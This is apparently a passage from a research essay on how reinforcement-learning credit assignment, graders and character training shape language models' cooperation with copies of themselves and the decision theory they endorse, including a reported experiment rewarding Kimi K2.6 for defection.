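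Researchers would also have to rule out a fixed habit. With the weights frozen, they could tell the model in its prompt how often its partner's move matches its own, whichever move it makes. With the standard payoffs, an evidential reasoner cooperates if the match rate is 90% and defects if it is 60%. A causal reasoner defects at both rates, and a habitual cooperator cooperates at both. If researchers then revealed the partner's move before the model chose, the evidential reasoner should defect.

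The games have to be one-shot, and the model has to understand that they are. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, an agent's cooperation affected what its partner did in later rounds, so both causal and evidential reasoners could have cooperated.

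## How gradient updates assign credit in the same dilemmas

Whether reinforcement learning strengthens cooperation or defection against a copy depends on which rewards an update credits to which actions. Suppose a network cooperates with probability p in the twin prisoner's dilemma, and its copy runs on the same weights but samples its action independently. Each player loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 if the other cooperates. If the copy cooperates with probability q, the network's expected payoff is 2q − p. The copy has the same policy, so q equals p and the expected payoff is p.

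### Two derivatives of one payoff

There are two ways to calculate what a small increase in p is worth. The total derivative lets q rise with p and equals 2 − 1 = +1, so training that follows it ends in cooperation. The partial derivative holds q fixed and equals −1, so training that follows it ends in defection.

Policy-gradient methods estimate a derivative from samples. After the network plays, the update makes the action it took more probable in proportion to the reward. Rare actions get a larger weight to compensate for being sampled less often. With this weighting, the average change in p is proportional to the mean reward after cooperating minus the mean reward after defecting. Given the weights, the copy's action is independent of the network's, so these means are 2p − 1 and 2p, and the difference is −1. A CDT agent makes the same comparison, as does an EDT agent that already knows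 its own cooperation rate.

Other ways of assigning credit give other results:

| Reward used in the update | Actions credited | Average change in p (per unit of step size) |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own | Its own | −1 |
| Network's own | Its own and the copy's | +1 |
| Sum of both players' rewards | Its own | +1 |
| Its own plus a fraction s of the copy's | Its own | 2s − 1 |

In the second row, the network's own action contributes −1 as before. The copy's action contributes +2, because the network gets 2 more when the copy cooperates. In the third row, the two rewards add up to the number of players who cooperated, so each act of cooperation raises the sum by 1.

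The values −1 and +1 equal natural selection's 2r − 1 when the assortment r is 0 and 1, respectively. If the copies use the same random draw with probability r and separate draws otherwise, crediting the network's own reward to its own action gives exactly 2r − 1 for values of r in between as well. At r = 1 the copies always act alike, so this ordinary method trains cooperation.

With separate draws, the ordinary method lowers the reward it is meant to raise. Suppose an update reduces p from 0.9 to 0.8. The network's expected payoff would rise from 0.9 to 1.0 if its copy stayed at 0.9, but the copy gets the same new weights, so the payoff falls to 0.8. Later updates keep lowering p until it is close to zero and both players get almost nothing.

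A developer gets the −1 by scoring each copy's transcript as a separate training example, and the +1 by having several copies work on a joint project and giving them all the score of the finished work. The developer can do either without thinking about decision theory.

### Scoring attempts against one another

A common way to train language models is to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare their scores. *ESSAM* (2026) explains that this is practical because the group's scores serve as the baseline, so the trainer doesn't need a second network of similar size to predict how well the model will do. In games between copies, this method has a built-in bias towards defection slightly stronger than the −1 above.

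Suppose a trainer samples 16 attempts at the dilemma, the group size researchers used to train the language model Kimi K2.6 on such games. Each attempt's score is its average payoff against the other 15. If k of the 16 cooperate, a defector faces k cooperators and scores 2k/15. A cooperator faces k − 1 cooperators and 16 − k defectors, and scores (2k − 17)/15. The group average is k/16, the share of cooperators.

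| Cooperators among 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

In every mixed group, a defector outscores a cooperator by 17/15 per opponent. Of this difference, 1 comes from what the cooperator gives up, and the other 2/15 arises because an attempt never plays itself, so a cooperator meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does. In the terms used for natural selection, the assortment r is −1/15, so 2r − 1 is −17/15.

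The update makes attempts that scored above the group average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. In a mixed group, defectors always score above the average and cooperators below it, so cooperation disappears, even though the average score falls with each cooperator lost. If all 16 attempts cooperate, every score equals the average and nothing changes until one attempt defects, scores 2, and is strongly reinforced.

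Many versions of the method also divide each attempt's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This removes all information about how much is at stake. With 12 cooperators, each cooperator gets −0.58 and each defector gets +1.73. These numbers would be the same if cooperating gave the partner 100 instead of 2, because the group contains only two different scores and the division fixes the distance between them.

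Pairing the attempts off, instead of scoring each against all the others, makes individual updates erratic without changing their average direction much. In a group of four with two cooperators, one of the three possible pairings matches the cooperators with each other. They get 1 each, the defectors get 0, and the update favours cooperation. In the other two pairings, each defector gets 2 and each cooperator gets −1. Averaged over all three pairings, a defector scores 5/3 more than a cooperator.

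A trainer could reverse the bias by giving every attempt its group's average score and comparing groups with one another. A group with 12 cooperators would then outscore one with 8, by 0.75 to 0.50, and all its attempts would share the credit. But this credit would be noisy, because each attempt accounts for only a sixteenth of its group's score, and defectors in a high-scoring group gain as much credit as the cooperators who raised its score. Developers therefore have an ordinary engineering reason to prefer individual credit, which trains defection here.

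### Learners that estimate the value of each action

Some algorithms learn values instead of adjusting action probabilities directly. They keep an estimate of the reward that follows each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try another. Bell and colleagues proved a general theorem about these algorithms in environments that respond to the learner's policy as well as its actions.

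Their everyday example is a self-driving car. A developer might have the car choose at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving, and find that careful days have fewer accidents and take little extra time. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. Once thousands of cars are known to drive carefully, people cut in front of them, and the advantage measured in the experiment shrinks. The experiment estimated a partial derivative, which holds other drivers' behavior fixed, but the outcome of deployment depends on the total derivative, which includes their response.

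They model Newcomb's problem in the same way. The learner's policy takes only the opaque box with probability p, and the predictor fills that box with the same probability. One-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing pays 15 if it is full and 5 if it is empty. On average, one-boxing earns 10p, two-boxing earns 10p + 5, and the policy earns 5 + 5p. These payoffs are the standard ones for the twin prisoner's dilemma multiplied by 5, with 5 added, so everything said about the copy also applies to the predictor.

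When a learner one-boxes 95% of the time, one-boxing earns 9.5 on average and two-boxing earns 14.5, so the learner shifts toward two-boxing. Once it one-boxes only 5% of the time, the averages are 0.5 and 5.5, and two-boxing still earns 5 more. The learner's overall average has fallen from 9.75 to 5.25, but none of its estimates connects the drop to the shift.

By the theorem, if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all optimal given that the learner follows that policy. This requires that, in the limit, the learner takes only actions whose estimated value is the highest or nearly the highest. It also requires that, if the policy converges, the learner's estimates approach the true average rewards under that policy. The proof idea is that if the final policy included an inferior action, accurate estimates would eventually reveal this,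 and the learner would stop taking it.

Standard algorithms such as Q-learning meet the condition on estimates if they store a separate value for each action, never stop exploring, lower their learning rates appropriately, and face an environment that responds continuously to the policy. In the Newcomb process, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time, and in the twin prisoner's dilemma it is to defect. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, so that neither player could gain by deviating alone.

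Without exploration, the theorem guarantees only that all actions the learner keeps taking are equally good, which is trivially true of any policy that always takes the same action. A learner that stopped exploring while it was one-boxing could go on one-boxing forever, because it would have no accurate estimate of the reward from two-boxing.

Ratifiable policies can be good. Suppose two copies get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing A is ratifiable, as is always choosing B, or choosing A a third of the time, since both options then have the same expected reward. A learner that settles on ratifiable policies may therefore find the best policy or get stuck with a worse one.

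A learner may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he predicted the man would choose. If Death can predict only the man's probabilities, tossing a fair coin is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that gives nearly all the probability to whichever action currently looks best can't toss a fair coin, so it can't converge. Learners that shift gradually towards the better action can converge in many problems. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which these learners also fail to converge, because they drift away from the only ratifiable policy when they are near it.

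They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays with the learner's own probabilities, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. In their simulations, learners cycled through the options in longer and longer phases when they nearly always took the action that looked best. They couldn't prove that convergence is impossible in this game.

The theorem's result depends on the predictor responding to the policy. If the predictor foresees each choice with 90% accuracy, including the outcome of the learner's random draw, one-boxing yields an average reward of 9 and two-boxing 6. The learner then one-boxes, as in Oesterheld's result about repeating what has worked well. Bell and colleagues consider a predictor who knows only the policy more realistic for AI, since someone with a program's source code can work out its probabilities without knowing its random draws.

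### Including the environment's response

A training method can follow the total derivative if it accounts for how the environment reacts to the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) sets up a general framework for this, in which rewards and state transitions both depend on the policy in use. It distinguishes a performatively stable policy, which is best in the environment it brings about, from a policy that brings about the best results. A performatively stable policy is closely related to a ratifiable one.

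In repeated retraining, the developer finds a good policy for the current environment, deploys it, lets the environment react, and starts again. Mandal and colleagues prove that a modified version of this process converges to a stable policy under certain assumptions, even if each round takes only gradient steps. In the Newcomb process, however, retraining fails in the first round. If the learner starts by one-boxing, the box is full, and the best response to a full box is to take both. Once that policy is deployed, the box is empty, but taking both is still best, so the process stabilizes at a payoff of 5 when the optimum is 10.

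*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for settling for stability and aims for algorithms that reach the optimum. In principle, this requires adding a gradient term for the policy's effect on the environment. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, that term is +2, which changes the gradient from −1 to +1.

How hard the term is to obtain depends on what responds to the policy. If it is a copy in the same training run, the developer has its actions and weights, and can also credit the network's reward to the copy's actions. If it is a human driver or an unknown predictor, nobody has a formula for the response, but a developer could measure it by deploying slightly different policies. In the Newcomb process, policies that one-box 45% and 55% of the time earn 7.25 and 7.75, which gives a slope of 5 and correctly favors more one-boxing.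 But the predictor has to react to each test policy separately, and a test on drivers could take months.

An agent that already knows how the environment responds doesn't need to learn it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tested an agent that compares whole policies on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. The researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It one-boxed whenever the accuracy was above 55%, which is optimal. At 55%, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 0.1, and 0.1 × $10 equals the $1 the agent gives up. The result shows that evaluating policies avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that an agent could learn how the predictor behaves by trial and error.

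Bell and colleagues also mention the possibility of a learner that predicts its return from a description of its whole policy instead of from individual actions. It would in principle learn that policies earn more when they one-box more often. They leave open how practical this is.

### Causal reasoning by someone who might be the copy

An agent can reason causally and still arrive at +1 rather than −1 if it isn't sure which player it is, so the two derivatives don't correspond neatly to non-causal and causal reasoning. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from a known argument about Newcomb's problem. A predictor might work by simulating the agent, in which case the agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. Suppose it assigns each possibility a probability of one half. If it is the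 simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If it is real, one-boxing forgoes $1,000. On average, one-boxing is better by $499,500, so CDT recommends it.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent might likewise think it is equally likely to be the original or the copy. Suppose it wants the original to do well, whichever of the two it is. Cooperating lowers the original's payoff by 1 if the agent is the original and raises it by 2 if the agent is the copy. The average is (−1 + 2)/2 = 1/2, so the agent cooperates. This is half the total derivative, because the agent divides its probability between the two players, while the total derivative adds their effects. Training also counts both effects when it credits the network's reward to both players' actions.

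The assumption about goals is essential. An agent that cares only about its own payoff defects, because cooperating lowers that payoff by 1 whichever role it turns out to have. Simulated agents in Newcomb's problem must likewise care about money that only the real agent will receive.

Cooper and colleagues generalise this to environments that depend on the policy in more complicated ways. In their account, a policy is acceptable to a causal reasoner with suitable beliefs about which instance it is exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise the expected payoff to first order, including the effect of the environment's response. Every optimal policy meets this condition.

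Some bad policies meet it too. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and faces the choice twice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she chooses as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulations, so Dorothea thinks she is one of them with probability 6/7.

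Three policies pass the test for Dorothea: always defecting (expected payoff about 2.08), cooperating about 36% of the time (about 1.68), and cooperating about 88% of the time (about 2.19). The second is the worst possible policy and the third is the best. Gradient training on the total derivative would move away from the worst policy after any small disturbance. It would reach the best policy if it started above 36% cooperation and constant defection if it started below, so the network's disposition after pretraining could determine the outcome.

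The method also requires the environment's response to be continuous, and its most general form requires the response to be differentiable. Cooper and colleagues describe discontinuous cases in which CDT doesn't always agree with the best policy, whatever reasonable theory the agent uses to judge which instance it is.

Where the method works, a model that cooperates with copies of itself may be reasoning causally while allowing that it might be the copy. Its cooperation alone therefore doesn't show that it reasons evidentially or follows a policy-level theory.

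### Graders who bring their own decision theory

So far the reward has been the payoff of a game the players play. Language models often get their reward instead from a grader who reads an answer and estimates how good it is. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, worked out when the grader's decision theory determines what the agent does and when the agent's own theory does.

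In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, if the grader sees how much money the agent received, that amount settles the grade and the agent's choice adds no information. A causal and an evidential grader would give the same grade, so an agent that wants a high grade wants the money. It takes one box if it follows EDT and two if it follows CDT.

Now suppose the money goes into an account the grader can't see, so the grader can base the grade only on the agent's choice. An evidential grader grades one-boxing higher, and a causal grader grades two-boxing higher. The agent's choice directly causes the grade, so CDT and EDT agents trying to get a good grade will both take one box for the evidential grader and two for the causal grader.

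After the agent has taken one box, a causal grader agrees that it has probably received the million, since she accepts the choice as evidence about what is in the box. But if she grades by her estimate of what the agent earned, she teaches it to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To teach it to take two, she has to give a grade that she knows is a poor estimate of what it earned.

Oesterheld assumes an agent that already understands its situation and deliberately maximises its grade. He doesn't model learning, and he leaves open which decision theory existing algorithms implement. Combining his result with the calculations above fills part of this gap. An evidential grader who thought that copies always choose the same action would give 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. With those grades, the ordinary policy-gradient method trains cooperation, because the grader has already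 accounted for the copy's response and the method only has to credit the grade to the network's own action.

Whether a grader favours defection depends on what she knows about the network as well as on her decision theory. Even an evidential grader gives defection the higher grade if she knows the network's cooperation rate and knows that the copies choose their actions independently, just as an EDT agent with the same knowledge would defect.

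According to Oesterheld's analysis, developers who want to decide such questions themselves should grade an action before observing its results. This makes the grades less accurate and may slow learning. If the grader looks at both the action and some of its results, both decision theories can affect behaviour, so the developer would need to get both right.

Natural selection has no grader, because the number of an organism's surviving offspring is a result that nobody has to estimate. Approval from parents and neighbours shapes what people learn, but it changes gene frequencies only through its effect on offspring. A model trained on grades, by contrast, could learn to cooperate with copies of itself because someone thought it should, even if cooperating never earned it anything in a game. The human precedent doesn't cover this possibility, because it relates a decision theory only to rewards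 that come from the environment.

### Whether the difference lies in gradients

In the game with a copy, natural selection and gradient training led to the same outcome when the pairing and the credit assignment were the same. This is an instance of a more general result that Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997. According to *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), they showed that a simple kind of reinforcement learning called cross learning becomes equivalent to the replicator dynamics, the standard equation for natural selection, in the continuous-time limit. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) restates the result for two-player games, in the limit where the learning rate goes to zero.

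The derivation takes a few lines. Rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. After each game, a cross learner moves the probability of the action it took towards 1, covering a fraction αu of the remaining distance, where u is the payoff and α the learning rate. The learner cooperates with probability p, which raises p by αu(1 − p), and defects with probability 1 − p, which lowers p by αup. On average, p therefore changes by

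αp(1 − p)(u_C − u_D),

where u_C and u_D are the average payoffs from cooperating and defecting. This is the replicator equation, with the probability of an action in place of the share of a type.

Rescaling the standard payoffs reduces a difference of 1 to 1/3. If a learner with α = 0.1 cooperates 10% of the time against a copy that draws its actions independently, its cooperation rate falls to 9.7%, on average, after one game. In the population with random pairing, the share of cooperators fell from 10% to 5.7% in one generation. Both processes follow the same curve towards zero, at different speeds.

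*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sums up the replicator dynamics as "Grow what is above average", a rule that also describes the group-relative method. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives an equation for how policies spread in a population of learners, and one of its terms corresponds directly to selection. However, random variation enters the equation differently from mutation in the standard evolutionary model.

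Policy gradients resemble the replicator dynamics less exactly. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the update for a network that converts a score for each action into probabilities, with the opponent's policy held fixed. Each score changes by the action's probability, p, times its advantage over the average payoff, which has the replicator form. But converting the change in scores into a change in probabilities multiplies it by a second factor of p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, the replicator factor is 0.0099, while the policy-gradient factor is about 0.0001.

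Rare behaviours therefore recover much more slowly under policy gradients than under natural selection. If ordinary training has reduced cooperation to 1% and the developer then switches to a shared reward, the first updates will barely increase it. Sampling slows recovery further, since 85% of groups of 16 would contain no cooperator. A population under natural selection that also starts with 1% cooperators returns to cooperation faster once assortment rises. The two processes differ here in speed, but not in which disposition they favour.

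Selection can also operate on top of reinforcement learning and change the outcome. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this with small learners that played a prisoner's dilemma against their past selves. Cooperating reduced an agent's present reward but improved the situation of its next self. The algorithms were meant to pursue only present reward, so the researchers expected them to defect. They treated cooperation as a failed test because a learner that invests in its future may also start to manipulate its surroundings.

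The outer loop was population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and replaces the less successful ones with altered copies of the more successful, tuning settings such as the learning rate. Some learners came to cooperate. With the standard payoffs, a learner that cooperates with probability p in every round averages 2p − p = p, so selecting whole learners by their results favours those that cooperate more. The individual update, however, takes the past self's move as given and reflects only the loss of 1 from cooperating.

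These toy experiments predate today's language models, but developers still compare training runs and keep the version that performs best. If the comparison includes tasks on which copies of a model work together, it creates some pressure towards cooperation. This pressure is probably weak, because a developer chooses among a handful of versions, while each version has gone through thousands of updates.

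Evolution-like methods are now used on large systems. In an evolution strategy, the trainer adds random noise to all the weights to make candidates, scores each one, and moves the weights towards those that did well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report the first successful use of this method to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. Earlier attempts had mostly changed only small parts of a model, according to *ESSAM*, which combines the method with another technique to improve mathematical reasoning while saving memory. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy because its training goal depends on how a model's answer relates to its statement about whether it knows the answer. The paper contrasts reinforcing a single action with evolution's evaluation of "patterns of life".

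When a training method scores whole sets of weights, whether it favours cooperation between copies depends on the opponent. Suppose the current weights cooperate with probability 0.5 and two candidates cooperate with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If each candidate plays a copy of itself, they earn 0.6 and 0.4, and training moves towards cooperation. If each plays the current weights, they earn 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, and training moves towards defection. If 16 candidates play one another and the trainer compares each with the group average, the slope is again −17/15.

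The sign depends on whether the copy changes along with the policy being evaluated. It doesn't depend on the use of gradients, since all three cases use the same evolution strategy, which computes no gradient through the network. For our ancestors, whether the copy changed too was determined by family structure. In training, it depends on how the developer chooses opponents and divides up the reward, often without noticing the effect.

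## Where language models get their explicit decision theory

The way a developer assigns credit can explain why a model cooperates or defects. It doesn't fully explain the arguments the model gives when asked which choice is rational, because the model learned to reproduce such arguments from the literature on Newcomb's problem before reinforcement learning began. Natural selection, by contrast, shaped human cooperation long before any of that literature existed.

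According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same language model, Anthropic first pretrained the model on text from the internet, other public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. It then trained the model further to make it an assistant with the values in Claude's constitution, a document that describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The decision theory a model endorses could therefore come from pretraining text, from rewards, or from deliberate character training.

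### Arguments learned from text

Pretraining text, from economics textbooks to LessWrong posts, contains arguments for every decision theory discussed so far. A pretrained model can continue any of these texts, so pretraining doesn't determine which theory the model will endorse.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal poll in which the major chatbots took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The policy-level theories recommend this combination, and so does EDT if the agent has already noticed the craving. The post suggests three possible explanations, which a poll can't distinguish: such views may be more common among people who write about decision theory online, human raters may have preferred them, or verbal reasoning may lead more easily to the option that earns the most money in the story.

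Reinforcement learning can then change a model's arguments as well as its choices. If attempts that end in defection score better, training strengthens whatever is more common in those attempts, which may include the argument that defection is rational.

### Measuring which theory a model endorses

Researchers measure models' views with DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem, games against copies and similar cases. Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues published it in 2024 as *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Oesterheld wrote most of the current version's 537 questions, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

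The 407 capability questions have correct answers. Some ask what CDT recommends in a given case, for instance. Random guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 questions ask what the model itself would do or which view it agrees with. Since these have no correct answers, researchers record whether each response agrees with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Some of these questions never mention decision theory. One might ask whether to vote in an election, and researchers would count voting as the EDT answer because one person's vote is evidence that similar people will vote too.

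In 2024, models that did better on the capability questions tended to agree more with EDT. These questions are now easy for the strongest models. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly. A model with that score can identify what each theory recommends, so if it prefers one, confusion between the theories is unlikely to be the reason.

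The link between capability and attitudes has also appeared in newer models. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card of an earlier Claude model, describes an almost linear relationship in Anthropic's results, with models that did better on the capability questions giving the EDT answer more often. But "EDT" is a misleading label for this trend, because FDT recommends the same answer to nearly all of the attitude questions. The two theories differ only in a few cases, such as Parfit's hitchhiker. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 said it did not endorse EDT.

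A model's answers to particular dilemmas needn't fit any single theory. Opus 4.7 didn't consistently follow FDT either. Emery Cooper checked the benchmark's questions and, leaving aside some ambiguous ones, found 17 on which Opus 4.7 didn't always give the EDT answer. On 13 of these, FDT agrees with EDT, so the model was departing from both. Only 2 were cases where the policy-level theories differ from ordinary EDT, which is where its departures from EDT would have been concentrated if it had been applying FDT throughout.

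Ambiguous questions are another difficulty. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will learn to behave more as CDT prescribes than as EDT does, and the model must say whether the assistant has a duty to warn her. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who rejects CDT might also think the assistant has no such duty.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in 100 of 100 samples when asked for the correct decision theory. Fable often added that it preferred this family of theories more generally. Most academic decision theorists favour taking both of Newcomb's boxes, which FDT advises against, so the models probably didn't get their answer from them. Text from LessWrong is a likelier source, although later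 training may have made the answers more uniform.

A reader of the note suggested instead that a pretrained model can imitate supporters of any theory and may pick the one the questioner seems likely to prefer. Few people know about FDT, and those who bring it up are usually sympathetic to it. But the researchers asked for the correct decision theory without naming any, which gave the models little evidence of the questioner's views beyond an interest in the subject.

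### Rewarding Kimi K2.6 for defection

The research note also describes a direct test of whether rewards can change the theory a model endorses. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, on 32 one-shot dilemmas against another instance of itself. In one of them, two stallholders at a one-day fair each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it, and the prompt says that the other stallholder has the same weights and is reading the same instructions. In some of the dilemmas, a lone defector received 10 instead of 2. None contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the dilemma.

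At each of 70 steps, Kimi made 16 attempts at every dilemma, for almost 36,000 attempts in all. The researchers scored the attempts in each group against one another, which favours defection. They trained only a small set of added weights and stopped once training converged.

In one attempt from the first step, Kimi first worked out that slashing the price is better whatever the other stallholder does. It then reasoned that an identical instance would reach the same conclusion, and chose to hold the price. It called this "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's term for choosing on the assumption that others who reason alike will choose alike. The causal argument can appear in cooperating attempts too, so training strengthens it only to the extent that it is more common in attempts that end in defection than in those that end in cooperation.

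Bell and colleagues' theory explains why Kimi learned to defect, but it doesn't predict what Kimi would then say about decision theory in general. In 1,000 samples, Kimi named CDT as the correct theory 3.4 times as often after training as before. When it favored another theory, it usually chose FDT, UDT or one of their relatives, and rarely EDT itself.

On the attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. If both directions had been equally likely, a split at least this favourable to CDT would occur about 5 times in a million. One more answer moved to CDT from agreeing with neither theory.

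The change extended beyond the kind of game that Kimi had played in training. Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, and 3 were about a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best as long as the others cooperate too. The remaining 3 were abstract. But both of the answers that moved towards EDT were also to abstract questions, so the net shift on abstract questions was a single answer. The evidence that training changed Kimi's general views therefore comes mainly from questions that the researchers asked separately:

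| Kimi's answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with CDT over EDT when told that LessWrong users favour one-boxing | 118 of 997 | 253 of 998 |
| Cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| LessWrong users are systematically overconfident | 80 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

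The second and third rows are hard to reconcile, because most people on LessWrong recommend cooperating in this dilemma. When a question mentioned the forum, Kimi returned to the conclusion that cooperation is rational. Training had changed which arguments Kimi used by default but had not removed the ones it had learned from text, and just naming the forum in the question could elicit them.

Text may also explain a side effect of training. In an earlier trial run, Kimi sided with CDT on the first of these questions and dismissed LessWrong users as amateurs. Just over half of the untrained model's answers in favour of CDT were also hostile to the forum. Training had mainly made answers in favour of CDT more common, and those answers tended to include the hostility. The researchers found little sign that training had made Kimi more hostile to LessWrong in general.

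### How far the endorsed theory followed the reward

The human precedent suggests that a system's explicit reasoning can depart from what the outer process rewarded, but Kimi's explicit views moved in the same direction as the rewarded act. One reader suggested that this happened because training a model on certain acts works somewhat like giving it evidence about what kind of reasoner it is. A writer who defects against a copy probably believes in CDT, so a model that has learned to defect also becomes more likely to write what a supporter of CDT would write. Nothing in natural selection links a person's cooperative habits this closely to their views on Newcomb's problem.

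But the shift was only partial. The net change of 22 answers was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT, so roughly 70 must have done so at the start, and more than 40 still did after training. More training of the same kind might not have changed them. Once all 16 attempts at a dilemma defect, they score equally and the updates stop, even if some defect for confused reasons and others give a textbook defence of CDT. A model could therefore learn to defect every time and still defend FDT in discussion.

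The experiment also covers only one model, and the researchers designed the dilemmas to make the effect as easy as possible to observe. They think it very unlikely that developers train released models in environments like these. In ordinary training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, though the total amount of training may be much larger. They have no good estimate of the overall effect and say later training might easily override it. Kimi could still reason about decision theory almost as well after training. It answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, and the small decline was hard to distinguish from chance.

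### Whether other theories also recommend defection

Some readers of the note objected that FDT probably recommends defection in this set-up too. They didn't work out the argument in detail, but there are at least two ways to support it. One is that two attempts begin with the same weights and prompt, but each writes its own long argument, with random variation throughout. An attempt's final choice may depend heavily on what it happened to write, and so may be only loosely connected to the other attempt's choice. With the standard payoffs, a loose connection isn't enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

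The scoring is another reason. Because credit depends only on how an attempt compares with its group, a group of 16 attempts gets no credit if all of them cooperate or all of them defect. The mutual benefit described in the prompt therefore has no effect on the update. A policy-level reasoner that knew this and cared only about credit would see no advantage in everyone cooperating. One reader proposed repeating the experiment with a prompt that fully explains how the training computes credit.

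EDT doesn't clearly favour cooperation here either, because its recommendation depends on how uncertain Kimi is about its own cooperation rate. In the research note's example, an agent's beliefs about its rate follow the Jeffreys prior, a standard U-shaped distribution that makes very high and very low rates likelier than middling ones. The variance of the rate is then 0.125, exactly half the total variance of the agent's action, and EDT is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

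If the objection is right, a reward for defection doesn't in itself count against FDT or EDT, and the shift towards CDT needs another explanation. A reader who raised the objection explained the shift by saying that the causal argument for defection is more straightforward and that people generally associate CDT with defecting in prisoner's dilemmas. On this view, the reward selected for defection, and CDT came with it because of associations from pretraining.

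If this explanation is right, rewarding cooperation should move a model away from CDT. One reader expected better multi-agent training to do this, since FDT, UDT and EDT are the main theories that a model already associates with cooperating with a copy. Another doubted it, because a model could instead learn to ask what its developer would want and cooperate for that reason. A reader of Redwood Research's blog also raised the case of copies that share their random draws, which would be a useful comparison. Researchers could train Kimi on the same dilemmas with shared draws, which would reward cooperation, and see whether its endorsed theory changed in the opposite direction.

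The Kimi result is also in tension with the trend in DTBench, where stronger models have so far endorsed CDT less. If reinforcement learning favours CDT, the most heavily trained models might be expected to endorse it more. One of the benchmark's developers takes the trend as evidence that AI companies don't yet do much of the relevant kind of multi-agent training. Companies probably also reward teams of agents for their joint results, which would favour cooperation. Alternatively, models may not act according to the theories they endorse, and one reader called for a benchmark of behaviour to test this.

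### Training a character

Developers can also influence a model's views by describing a character and training the model to fit it. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* to make models more cautious with money and other resources, and measured the models' decision-theoretic attitudes before and after training.

They wrote 12 descriptions of a risk-averse agent. For each one, a copy of the model with the description in its prompt served as the teacher. Another copy, the student, answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions without seeing the description. Training then adjusted the student's probabilities for each token of its answers towards the teacher's. The student learned to write as though the description were always in its prompt. Its training didn't depend on how any decision turned out.

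Dhoot and colleagues trained four models with 9 to 31 billion weights, aiming to change their attitudes to risk. On DTBench, agreement with EDT fell somewhat in all four, and agreement with CDT rose in three. In a separate test, the models' tendency to take one box changed only modestly. The researchers count decision theory among the things that stayed relatively unchanged, but even these weak effects suggest that character training can change a model's decision theory by accident.

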